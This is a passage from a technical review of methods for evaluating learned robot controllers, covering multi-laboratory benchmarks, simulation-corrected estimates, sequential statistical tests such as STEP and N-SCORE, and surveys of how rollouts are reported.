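The fullest application of this procedure so far comes from the same institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) tested whether training on many tasks makes a controller better at each one. The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, then fine-tuned it for individual tasks. The baseline for each task was a controller trained from scratch on that task alone.

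The team ran 1,800 real rollouts in blind, randomised trials with controlled starting states. Each controller had 50 real rollouts, and usually 200 in simulation, for each task under each condition, either nominal or deliberately changed. The team tried to set the difficulty of the tasks so that about half of the rollouts would succeed.

The experiment has the design needed to compare standard and robust training, although training on many tasks is not strictly robust training, because its main purpose is not to withstand disturbance. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training, the fine-tuned model was significantly better than the baseline on 3 under nominal conditions and on 10 under changed conditions. It was significantly worse on one simulated task in each condition.

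The rise from 3 to 10 does not by itself prove greater robustness, because if both controllers do very well on a task under nominal conditions, a difference between them may not show until a disturbance makes the task harder. But the gap also widened when the team pooled the simulated tasks, which is better evidence of robustness.

The real trials also favour the fine-tuned model, but less clearly than the simulated ones. The model was significantly better on two of three tasks under nominal conditions and on two of five under changed conditions. It was ahead under both sets of conditions when the team pooled the tasks. The real trials had a quarter as many rollouts per task, so they could easily have missed differences that the simulated ones detected.

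Even with 1,800 rollouts, the study's uncertainty ranges apply only to the checkpoints tested and do not include variation between training runs with different seeds. That variation could matter. On the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 nominal rollouts, much like Cowling's SmolVLA, but it did not show this fault under changed conditions. A model trained from another seed might have shown the fault on a different task or not at all. The team also discovered after the trials an error in how they had normalised the training data, which blind testing cannot correct.

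### Different scenes in seven universities

Few laboratories can run so many rollouts, and any one laboratory has a limited number of rooms, tables and objects. *Train Offline, Test Online* let other researchers use a shared arm. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead distributed the testing over seven universities that owned the same type of robot arm.

An evaluator asks a central server for two controllers. The server picks them at random from a pool and returns only the network addresses at which they run. The evaluator chooses any scene and instruction, then runs both controllers one after the other from closely matched starting states. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, states which was better and explains why. The next comparison can use a different scene, so universities don't have to reproduce each other's scenes.

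To turn these preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues adapted the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one number for its ability and calculates the chance of winning from the difference. The ordinary version assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. Theirs allows for several hidden types of task:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big].$$

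Here $\theta_A$ is the general ability of controller A, $\psi_{A,t}$ is its strength or weakness on tasks of type $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of that type, and $\nu_t$ is how often the type occurs. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so each term is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If both controllers succeed 95% of the time on a type of task, only about one comparison in ten has one success and one failure. At a 50% success rate, half of comparisons do, which is why Toyota's team aimed for that level.

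Atreya and colleagues ranked seven controllers using 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the ranking, they also ran every controller on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. For the same number of rollouts, the pairwise comparisons gave a ranking closer to this exhaustive one than conventional testing at a single site did. The check somewhat favours their method, because the exhaustive ranking used tasks that RoboArena's own evaluators had chosen. But a varied set of tasks is a reasonable test for a controller that is supposed to work in many places.

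Spreading rollouts over several laboratories also improves the estimate of how a controller will do elsewhere. Suppose its true success rate is around 50% and varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 200 rollouts in one laboratory, the estimate of its average success rate across laboratories has a standard error of about 11 points, almost all of it from the choice of laboratory. Forty rollouts in each of five laboratories reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

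The disadvantage is that nobody can say what caused a difference. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which presents a newer system for testing robots in many places, points out that RoboArena's open design makes it difficult to change one factor at a time, and that RoboArena covers only one type of arm. The task types in the formula do not help identify the cause, because the software infers them from the preferences and they may not correspond to a factor such as dim light or a moved camera.

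Atreya and colleagues used a vision-language model to label each scene's lighting and clutter. With these labels, one could check whether a robust controller beats a standard one more often in dim scenes than in bright ones. Each comparison would be fair because both controllers faced the same scene. But the dim scenes may also have different tables, objects and tasks, so the lighting might not be the reason for a difference in win rate.

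Evaluators could restore some experimental control by running both controllers twice in each scene, once as arranged and once after a prescribed change, such as switching off the main light. The difference between the standard controller's drop in performance and the robust controller's, averaged over many scenes, would then measure how much robust training helps against that change. This requires four rollouts per scene instead of two, but evaluators can still choose the scene.

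### A common station

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) kept the robot and task fixed and varied the model. An arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned π0.5, SmolVLA, ACT and GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on the same 449 demonstrations. A scheduler picks the next model at random. The operator does not know which model is running and may intervene only to stop the robot for safety. People also did the task by remote control on the same arm, as a reference for speed.

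The station gives each model the same kinds of object but does not reproduce their starting layout in the bin, so the trials are less closely matched than in the T-shirt experiment. Random order makes it unlikely that one model gets mostly easy layouts over many rollouts, but this could still happen in a short test.

Arkhangelskiy also deliberately varied the positions of the external camera and the bins. When the camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides, the source bin partly hid the destination from the camera. The table gives the completion rates.

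| Model | Same side | Opposite sides | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 57.8% | 35.6% | 22.2 |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% | 6.1 |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% | 4.0 |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% | 2.6 |

GR00T came first in one camera arrangement and π0.5 in the other. Both models had similar numbers of rollouts in each, so their overall comparison was fair. If a laboratory had tested only one arrangement, its camera placement would have decided the winner. Chance may have exaggerated GR00T's drop, which is the largest of four, but it suggests that testing at a fixed station can miss a weakness, however carefully the testers keep everything in place.

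The winner also depended on which measure was used. Arkhangelskiy's main measure divides the average time a person needs per item by the time the model needs, and counts a permanently lost item as 240 seconds. On this measure, π0.5 scored 13.8%, GR00T 13.3%, ACT 10.5% and SmolVLA 6.4%. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds. ACT was the most likely to beat a randomly chosen human time, because it was often quick when it worked.

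Blinding has limits on both systems. At PhAIL, a reviewer who later marked the timing of events on video was not blind, since, as Arkhangelskiy notes, the smoothness of a movement or the style of a grasp can reveal which model is running. The operator sees the same movements during the rollout. An evaluator who has watched hundreds of rollouts may recognise a controller within seconds. RoboArena asks evaluators to judge which controller did better, which leaves more room for bias than counting spoons. Testers could measure how often evaluators recognise a controller by asking them to guess which one they had just seen.

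### Official test methods and agreement between testers

Official test methods standardise the apparatus so that other laboratories can build it. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes methods for response robots, the remotely driven machines that bomb squads and rescue teams use. The methods, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to develop, specify obstacles such as stairs, ramps and uneven wooden terrain, and how many times the robot has to repeat the test. A staircase of given dimensions is far easier to copy than a cluttered kitchen, and testers can increase its difficulty by a known amount.

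These methods assess a robot together with its human driver. A driver who practises on the official stairs will probably get better at other stairs. A learned controller is less certain to do so, because training on one apparatus can teach it movements that work only there. Laboratories that test learned controllers on such apparatus would therefore have to hide some of its dimensions from developers, as RoboDojo does with some of its layouts.

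Even with identical apparatus, two testers may get different results. Standards organisations distinguish repeatability, which is agreement when the same tester repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement between laboratories. If $s_r^2$ is the variance of repeated results within a laboratory and $s_L^2$ is the variance between laboratories, the variance that matters to someone comparing results from two places is

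$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2.$$

More rollouts in one laboratory reduce the sampling error but not the error from differences between laboratories. When both laboratories test the same two controllers, much of the between-laboratory error cancels out of the difference between the controllers' scores. Rerunning the standard controller alongside the robust one is therefore safer than copying its score from another laboratory's paper.

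Learned controllers have had little testing of this kind, but some results suggest that agreement can't be assumed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' eight failures came from one controller in one laboratory, before and after a change to the room. At PhAIL, software that counted successful placements agreed exactly with the operator's count in only 573 of 995 episodes. The other 422 needed a manual review, although the ranking was the same when Arkhangelskiy used only the reviewed episodes. Since even counts of spoons in a bin differed this often, judgements such as "folded neatly" will need detailed rules. Toyota's team set up a separate check on how reliably its evaluators filled in their forms.

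Rankings also vary between studies. In Cowling's tests, ACT trained on 100 demonstrations did better than π0.5 trained on 200, while on PhAIL's main measure π0.5 was ahead of ACT. Neither result refutes the other, because the tasks, arms, scores and versions of ACT all differed. However, a developer who had read only one of the studies would have expected the wrong model to do better on the other study's robot.

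### The software around the model

The version of ACT matters because a rollout tests the whole system, including the cameras, the low-level control loop and the software that passes commands to the robot. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment that changed only this software. OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, it waited for another response from the model between commands. The modified controls let it adjust movement speed and send several commands at once.

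| Measure | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both sides used the same model and could call it the same number of times. Each side made only ten attempts, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Someone comparing two models with different control software could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between the models.

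Anthropic found a similar dependence in tests of language models on robots. Newer models using low-level methods to control an arm were better at reaching and grasping than older ones, but completed the whole task in at most 5.5% of attempts. The models were more successful when they could delegate the movements to a pretrained vision-language-action model. A language model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states what the model could delegate.

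PhAIL's four models, which are ordinary learned controllers, plan between 16 and 100 steps at a time. Two output relative movements and two output absolute positions. Arkhangelskiy trained each model with its developer's default recipe, without tuning it. The results can help someone choose between these packages, but they cannot separate the effects of the network, the training and the command format. To isolate the effect of robust training, testers have to compare controllers with and without it using the same cameras, command rate, planning length, motor gains and time limit. If one controller needs a different setting to work well, testers can run both controllers with both settings.

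### Adding simulated runs to a few real ones

Real rollouts are slow, so simulation may help by narrowing down which controllers to test on real robots. NVIDIA reports that the rankings on RoboLab, the simulated benchmark by Yang and colleagues, correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, which is encouraging for this use. But the ranked controllers include some very weak ones that almost any test would place last, and even a correct ranking does not show how often a controller succeeds on a real robot.

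Simulated success rates can be too high or too low. Toyota's team expected tasks to be easier in simulation, but two had higher success rates on the real robot. In one, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit was probably too short. When the team applied the same limit to the real rollouts, the success rate fell to a similar level. The team could not explain the difference in the other task, placing a kiwi in the centre of a table.

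Statistical methods such as prediction-powered inference use a small number of real rollouts to correct a large number of simulated ones. Testers draw $n$ scenarios at random and run each both on the robot and in the simulator. They then simulate another $N$ scenarios drawn in the same way. The estimated real success rate is

$$\hat p = \bar S_N + (\bar R_n - \bar S_n),$$

where $\bar S_N$ is the success rate in the additional simulations, and $\bar R_n$ and $\bar S_n$ are the real and simulated success rates in the paired scenarios. The bracket estimates the simulator's bias. On average over repeated trials, the result is correct even if the simulator is poor, because any constant optimism in $\bar S_N$ also appears in $\bar S_n$ and cancels.

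A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a controller succeeds in 70% of simulated and 60% of real scenarios, and the two outcomes differ in 15% of the pairs. With 50 pairs and 2,000 further simulations, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 real rollouts alone. The simulations improve precision about as much as 33 extra real rollouts would. If the outcomes differ in 40% of the pairs, the standard error rises to 8.9 points, which is worse than using the real rollouts alone. Testers can avoid this by giving the simulated results less weight.

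With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the fraction of real rollouts saved at a given precision equals the square of the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the rollouts, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths. The method works best where the starting state mostly decides the outcome, as it did with the T-shirts. If success from the same starting state depends largely on chance, even a perfect simulator cannot reach a high correlation.

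Testers also have to measure the correction separately for each controller. Robust training often uses simulated noise or pushes, so a robust controller may do unusually well in simulation. If testers applied the standard controller's correction to both, they would count this advantage as real.

The guarantee holds only for the robot, the room and the kind of scenario that the testers used in their real rollouts. A correction based on A's 13 successes in 20 rollouts would have been out of date as soon as the laboratory was rearranged, and no number of further simulations would have predicted the eight failures.

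## Statistical analysis: how many rollouts a comparison needs

A second set of rollouts will usually give a different score, even with the same laboratory, robot and controllers. Statistical tests estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. The 2021 robot trials by Lechner and colleagues are small enough to work through by hand. The standard following network passed all 7 paths, and the networks trained at safety levels 1, 2 and 3 passed 5, 4 and 0 of the same paths.

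### Seven scenarios, one run each

Suppose all runs are independent and the kind of training has no effect. In the comparison of 7 passes with 5, the two failures are then equally likely to fall on any two of the 14 runs. There are 91 such pairs, and in 21 of them both failures belong to the level 1 network, which gives a probability of 0.23. A two-sided test also includes the 21 pairs in which both failures belong to the other network, which doubles the probability to 0.46. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of training has no effect. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, the 5% level.

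But the runs were not independent, because both networks drove the same paths and some paths were harder than others. A sign test allows for this by counting only the scenarios that exactly one network passed. There were two such scenarios, and the level 1 network failed both. If the networks were equally good, each of these scenarios would be like a coin toss, and the same network would fail both with probability 0.5.

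| Network compared with the standard one | Fisher's test, runs treated as independent | Sign test, paired by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, 5 of 7 passed | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Level 2, 4 of 7 passed | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Level 3, 0 of 7 passed | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

Five losses and no wins would give p = 0.0625 in the sign test, and six losses would give p = 0.031. With one run per scenario, a controller must fail at least six scenarios that the other passes before the difference reaches the 5% level. Each scenario with the opposite result raises this number. Only the level 3 result is significant by this test. The results for levels 1 and 2 don't establish whether robust training reduced performance, since a test this small can detect only an almost total failure.

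Among the gesture networks, the one trained with a perturbation budget of 2 made more harmful misreadings than the standard one in all seven scenarios, so the p-value for this comparison is also 0.016. The network trained with a budget of 1 did better than the standard one in two scenarios and worse in two.

### What a success rate leaves open

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a controller succeeds in all of $n$ runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which such a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

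$$p^n = 0.025.$$

For 20 successes in 20 runs, this gives a lower limit of 83%, and *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, gives the same figure (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). A controller that succeeds in all 20 runs may therefore still fail about one time in six. For the standard network's seven passes, the lower limit is 59%.

When there are some failures, the Wilson interval is a common choice, for example in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). For $k$ successes in $n$ runs, its two ends are

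$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{\tfrac{k(n-k)}{n} + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With ten runs, 5 successes are compatible with true rates from 24% to 76%, and 8 successes with rates from 49% to 94%. According to Yang and colleagues, ten runs leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 runs about 10. Arkhangelskiy puts the number needed for 5 points at about 380.

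Comparing two controllers takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. Testers usually plan for a power of 80%, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average is $\bar p$, each controller needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

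independent runs.

| True success rates | Runs per controller |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed. By the same formula, Toyota could reliably detect only differences of at least about 27 percentage points from a success rate of 50% with its 50 real rollouts per task, and at least about 14 points with its 200 simulated rollouts.

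### What counts as an independent run

These numbers hold only if each run is an independent sample of whatever the conclusion is about. If a team wants to know how a controller performs in hallways in general, a hundred runs in one hallway provide a hundred samples of its behaviour there but only one sample of hallways.

To see what this does to a comparison, suppose two controllers each run $m$ times in each of $k$ scenarios. The variance of the estimated difference between them is

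$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{v}{km}.$$

Here $\sigma_s$ measures how much the true difference varies from one scenario to another, and $v$ is the variance of the difference within a single pair of runs. If $\sigma_s = 0.3$ and $v = 0.4$, ten runs in each of five scenarios give a standard error of 16 percentage points. One run in each of 50 scenarios gives 10 points with the same total number of runs. With only five scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 13 points, however many runs are added.

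Repeats can still show whether a failure in a particular scenario was bad luck, and they are enough if the conclusion is limited to the scenarios tested. But an interval calculated from the total number of runs will be too narrow for a claim about new scenarios. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), which tests robot controllers with a memory, combines the rollouts from all the tasks in a benchmark and notes that its intervals reflect the number of rollouts, not the variation between tasks.

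Training seeds are a separate source of variation. Suppose that success rates vary between seeds of the same method with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is modest compared with the differences Cowling found between SmolVLA seeds. If a team trains one network with each of two methods, the estimated difference between the methods has a standard error of about 14 points, even after a million rollouts. With five seeds per method, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

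The number of seeds also limits how small a p-value a test can produce. A simple permutation test treats each trained network's success rate as a single observation and calculates how often a random division of the networks into two groups would separate them at least as clearly. With three seeds per method there are only 20 divisions, so even if every robust network beats every standard one, the two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four seeds it can fall to 0.03. *LLMs as MDP Designers*, which tests software that generates and trains controllers automatically, computes its intervals from ten complete repetitions of generation and training, so they include the variation between training runs.

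### Pairing by scenario

When both controllers face the same scenarios, each scenario has one of four outcomes: both succeed, both fail, or only one of them succeeds. The first two contain no information about which controller is better. McNemar's test uses the other two, and its exact version is the sign test applied above. If the controllers disagree in a share $\psi$ of the scenarios and their success rates differ by $\delta$, the number of scenarios needed for 80% power is about

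$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For true success rates of 60% and 70%, this gives 155 scenarios if the controllers' outcomes differ in 20% of them. If the outcomes are independent, they differ in 46% of scenarios and the number rises to 359, about the same as without pairing. Pairing therefore helps most when both controllers tend to fail in the same scenarios. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on multi-fingered robot hands, gives 57 pairs for a difference of 20 percentage points, which corresponds to outcomes that differ in 30% of scenarios. For a difference of 5 points, Arkhangelskiy calculates 600 to 1,500 pairs.

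Testers should report the size of the difference as well as a p-value. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this for robots that work together while exchanging few messages. It counts the scenarios that only the candidate policy passed (gains) and those that only the reference policy passed (losses), then calculates confidence limits for both proportions. It subtracts the upper limit for losses from the lower limit for gains to get a cautious estimate of the difference. The study uses new scenarios for this final comparison because a policy selected partly by luck would score too high if it were tested on the same scenarios again.

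### Several comparisons at once

If a team makes twenty comparisons at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, it should still expect one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For the three robust following networks, this lowers the threshold to 0.0167, so the level 3 result (p = 0.0156) is still narrowly significant.

If the team also counts the two comparisons of gesture networks, the limit is 0.01, and none of the five results can pass the paired test. The smallest p-value that seven scenarios with one run each can produce is 0.0156. With this design, a result can pass only if the team counts at most three comparisons, however poorly the losing controller performs.

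Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often less strict. It compares the smallest of $K$ p-values with $0.05/K$, the next smallest with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of any false finding is still at most 5%.

The team needs to correct for multiple comparisons if it would report any one of the results as a finding. It doesn't need to if it claims only that one controller is better on every task. It would make that claim wrongly only if it got a false positive on a task where the controller is not better, and the test for that task already limits that risk.

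### Stopping when the result looks good

Results on a real robot arrive one at a time, so a team can stop as soon as one controller is significantly ahead, or add runs if the p-value is 0.08. Both practices make false positives more likely, because each extra check is another chance to find a significant difference by luck. If two controllers are equally good and a team checks at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the probability that at least one check finds a significant difference is about 19%. With 100 checks it is about 37%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in simulation. Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of runs, produced false positives more than 5% of the time when it was applied at the 5% level after each new pair of results.

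In a sequential test, results can be checked repeatedly because each check requires stronger evidence than a single final test would. With ten planned checks, for instance, a significance threshold of about 1% at each check keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5%. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the difference between controllers, because a test is more likely to stop when the leading controller has been lucky. The estimated size of the difference is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that a difference exists.

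### STEP

Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP for the small numbers of rollouts usual in robotics. Before the trials, the testers choose an acceptable risk of a false finding, say 5%, and a maximum number of rollouts. STEP then calculates which scores are clear enough to stop at. After 20 rollouts of each controller, for example, the testers might be able to stop if the successes stood at 18 to 9, but not at 15 to 11.

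The algorithm finds these scores by calculating how likely each possible score would be if the controllers had equal success rates, for rates from very low to very high. It spreads the allowed 5% risk of a false finding equally over the planned rollouts. After each rollout, it allows stopping at as many scores as it can while keeping the accumulated risk within the share released so far. If the testers reach the maximum number of rollouts without reaching a stopping score, the result is "undecided".

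One real-world test compared an early and a late checkpoint from the same training run on folding a towel with two robot arms. The early checkpoint succeeded in 56% of its 50 rollouts and the late one in 92% of its 50, although their held-out errors differed by only 16%. STEP needed only the first 19 of these rollouts to detect the difference in success rate. With a maximum of 500 planned rollouts instead of 50, it would have needed 23, so setting a high maximum adds few rollouts.

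The 50 rollouts consisted of ten from each of five starting states, all similar to the training data. The result is therefore good evidence about those two checkpoints in those five states, but it is weaker evidence about new states and does not account for variation between training seeds.

Smaller differences remained undecided after 100 rollouts each. One was between two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA (76%) and Octo (68%). Another was between Octo's results with distracting objects in 20% of the scenes (68%) and in 40% (59%). Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming differences of this size would take about 500 rollouts.

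Comparing scenes that all have distracting objects with scenes that have none would have needed far fewer rollouts. Both conditions mixed the two kinds of scene, and the share with distractors differed by only 20 percentage points. If the drop of 9 points is real and comes from the distractors, their full effect is 45 points, from 77% without them to 32% with them. Detecting an effect that large would require only about 18 rollouts per condition.

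The headline figure for STEP, up to 32% fewer rollouts, is relative to other sequential tests. It comes from a simulated comparison on three tasks, in which STEP needed 392 rollouts per controller and the other two methods needed 554 and 578. A fixed plan would have used 1,500. STEP requires each rollout to be scored as a success or failure, and starting states to be drawn independently from the same distribution. It uses only each controller's total number of successes, so running both controllers on the same scenarios gives it no advantage.

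### Partial credit

A controller that does 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero if only complete success counts. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed N-SCORE, a sequential test for any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. It tracks a number $X$ that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of rollouts:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big(1 + \xi_n (r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big).$$

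Here $r_{1,n}$ is the new controller's score, $r_{0,n}$ is the baseline's, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from earlier results. The new controller counts as better once $X$ reaches 20, a threshold that sets the risk of a false finding at 5%.

$X$ behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes a fraction $\xi_n$ of it on the new controller in each round. If the new controller is no better, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that $X$ ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the testers check it. This remains true if the two rollouts share a scenario, so the testers can pair them.

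The seven following scenarios make a simple example. Suppose a gambler stakes 0.6 on the standard network in every round. Each scenario that only the standard network passes multiplies $X$ by 1.6. Against the level 3 network, $X$ reaches 26.8 at the seventh scenario, which is enough. Against the level 1 network, it reaches only 2.56.

Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to existing data from Toyota's trials. The table gives the total number of rollouts for two controllers on five tasks.

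| Trials | Fixed plan | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE saved 70% of the rollouts in simulation and 43% on real robots. An older test of the same general type needed 604 and 260 rollouts with the same scores, so most of the saving came from early stopping and the more detailed scores, not from how N-SCORE chooses the stakes. N-SCORE was more useful for ranking four controllers from RoboArena, the testing network of seven universities. It separated all of them in 1,419 rollouts, while the older test used 1,881 and left one pair undecided. STEP remains the better choice when the only outcomes are success and failure.

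Partial credit also changes what the comparison measures. In an apple-cutting task, N-SCORE found a difference in progress after 29 rollouts per controller, while no test found a difference in success within 50. A developer who needs the apple cut may not care which controller gets further before failing. Testers should therefore choose the main score before the trials start.

Like any such test, N-SCORE limits the chance that a useless change passes. It does not limit the share of passing changes that are useless, although its main theorem, as printed, mixes up the two. If one in ten new training methods really helps, and a team tests 100 of them with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, it should expect 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, which means 36% of its findings would be false.

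### Ranking more than two controllers

Ranking seven controllers involves 21 pairs, so the Bonferroni correction leaves each pair only 1/21 of the permitted risk of error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that passes each decided pair's share to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. The method also chooses which controller to run next, giving priority to those in the undecided pairs with the largest share.

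Testers can use simulated results to predict which pairs will be easy and give those pairs more of the risk at the start. If the prediction is wrong, the ranking takes longer but the guarantee still holds. Even a good prediction helped only a little in a towel-folding test, where AnyRank needed 195 rollouts with it and 204 without.

AnyRank's largest saving in rollouts over a sequential Bonferroni test was about 50%, for four RoboArena controllers. On artificial data with a limit of 500 rollouts per controller, the saving was 6% for five controllers and 13% for ten. With all the available data on seven RoboArena controllers, AnyRank put four in a definite order but could not separate the other three from each other or from the top two of those four.

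RoboArena's own ranking, based on which controller wins more comparisons, produces a complete order, but Badithela and colleagues show that it can put a controller with a lower average score first. Suppose one controller scores 1 in 70% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, while another scores 0.8 or 0.9 equally often. The first wins 70% of their comparisons, although its average is 0.7 and the other's is 0.85. Badithela and colleagues count this as an error, but it is one only if the ranking is meant to reflect average scores.

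AnyRank assumes that rollouts are independent and that conditions do not drift. Badithela and colleagues found no significant drift for any of their 34 controllers. In most experiments they allowed a 10% risk of a false order in each direction of a comparison, so the total risk could reach 20% for two controllers with exactly the same average. They consider exact ties very unlikely, but a team that wants to keep the total risk at 10% even then can allow 5% in each direction.

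### A plan for 400 rollouts

Suppose a team has time for 400 rollouts, about 33 hours at five minutes each, to compare a standard controller with a robust one. The team draws 100 scenarios at random from the range of situations the robot will face at work. Each controller runs twice in each scenario, once under ordinary conditions and once with a disturbance of fixed strength. The team randomises the order of the runs and uses a blinded evaluator.

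Before starting, the team names two main comparisons, nominal success and perturbed success, and uses Holm's method to keep the overall risk at 5%. With 100 scenarios, the test has at least 80% power to find a difference of 20 points in perturbed success, as long as the controllers disagree in no more than 40% of the scenarios. The results might look like this:

| Outcome in a scenario | Nominal | Perturbed |
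|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 82 | 30 |
| Only the standard controller succeeds | 7 | 10 |
| Only the robust controller succeeds | 3 | 30 |
| Both fail | 8 | 30 |

The robust controller succeeds in 60% of the scenarios under disturbance, and the standard one in 40%. The sign test on 30 wins and 10 losses gives a p-value of 0.002, below the limit of 0.025.

Under nominal conditions, the robust controller succeeds in 85% of scenarios, compared with 89% for the other controller (p = 0.34). The team should not conclude that robustness left nominal performance unchanged, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 2. Ruling out a loss of more than 5 points would require about 250 nominal scenarios, even if there were no true difference and the controllers disagreed in only a tenth of them.

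The standard controller lost 49 points under the disturbance and the robust one lost 25, so robust training reduced the loss by 24 points. If the nominal and perturbed results vary independently from scenario to scenario, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 11 to 37 points.

A sequential test could reduce the number of perturbed rollouts. With results like these and well-chosen stakes, a test in the style of N-SCORE would need about 70 scenarios to show that the robust controller is better under disturbance, at a 2.5% risk of a false positive. The team could use the 60 rollouts saved to run 30 more nominal scenarios, where it is less clear which controller is better. They would have to write down the rule for stopping and reallocating rollouts before the first rollout.

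These conclusions apply to the two trained networks. To compare the training methods, the team can train five networks with each method and test each pair of networks on 20 of the 100 scenarios. With a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, this reduces the standard error of the difference between the methods under perturbation from about 15 points to 9. It requires eight more training runs but no extra rollouts.

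## Surveys of published practice: what reports leave out

Few published comparisons use close to 400 rollouts, and some papers do not give the number. Arkhangelskiy lists 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that report tests of learned controllers on real robots. The papers typically report 10 to 20 runs of each controller per condition, and none gives confidence intervals or uses a paired test. The tests of RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, included only 10 to 15 runs per task, although they totalled about 6,000 runs.

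Arkhangelskiy gives no rule for choosing the 13 papers. They include those that introduced PhAIL's four models, or earlier versions of them, and other famous systems, so the list represents prominent work better than typical work. Arkhangelskiy lists Toyota's blind trials, which did report uncertainty, separately below the 13 as an exception. If they are counted, one paper in 14 reported uncertainty. Even if the 13 were a random sample, finding no intervals in them would be compatible with up to a quarter of all papers reporting intervals.

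Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey of multi-fingered hands is larger and better documented. Of its 113 papers that present a method, 89 include tests on a real robot, and 19 of those 89 give no number of trials. Where papers gave a number per task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common value was 10. Papers since 2025 give a number slightly more often than older ones, but those numbers are no larger. Abuelsamen also compared papers with their published code where possible, and in 8 of 63 cases the training objective in the code differed from the printed one. Such a mismatch would matter a great deal for robust training, where one weight in the objective may be the only difference between two controllers.

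Abuelsamen built the collection from six reading lists of well-known works and extended them by searching until mid-September 2026. The search favoured recent preprints in English and missed a highly relevant paper that one of the collected papers used as its baseline. Abuelsamen extracted the data with help from a language model. Any paper whose number of trials was overlooked would be counted among the 19 that gave none, so the true count may be lower.

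*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) gives the same range of 10 to 20 real trials per condition, again without confidence intervals. This November survey is a narrative review. Pei kept no complete search log or count of rejected papers and gives no tally to support the range, so the range is an informed impression. The survey also covers much of the same literature as Abuelsamen's, so their agreement is less informative than it looks.

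None of the three reviews looked specifically at comparisons of standard and robust training, so it is unknown how common the following faults are in such comparisons. Each fault can make the worse controller look better even when every printed number is correct.

### Small drops from a low start

Suppose a disturbance reduces a weak controller's success rate from 40% to 36% and a strong controller's from 90% to 72%. The weak controller loses 4 percentage points, or 10% of its successes, while the strong one loses 18 points, or 20%. The weak controller looks more robust by either measure, although the strong one still succeeds twice as often.

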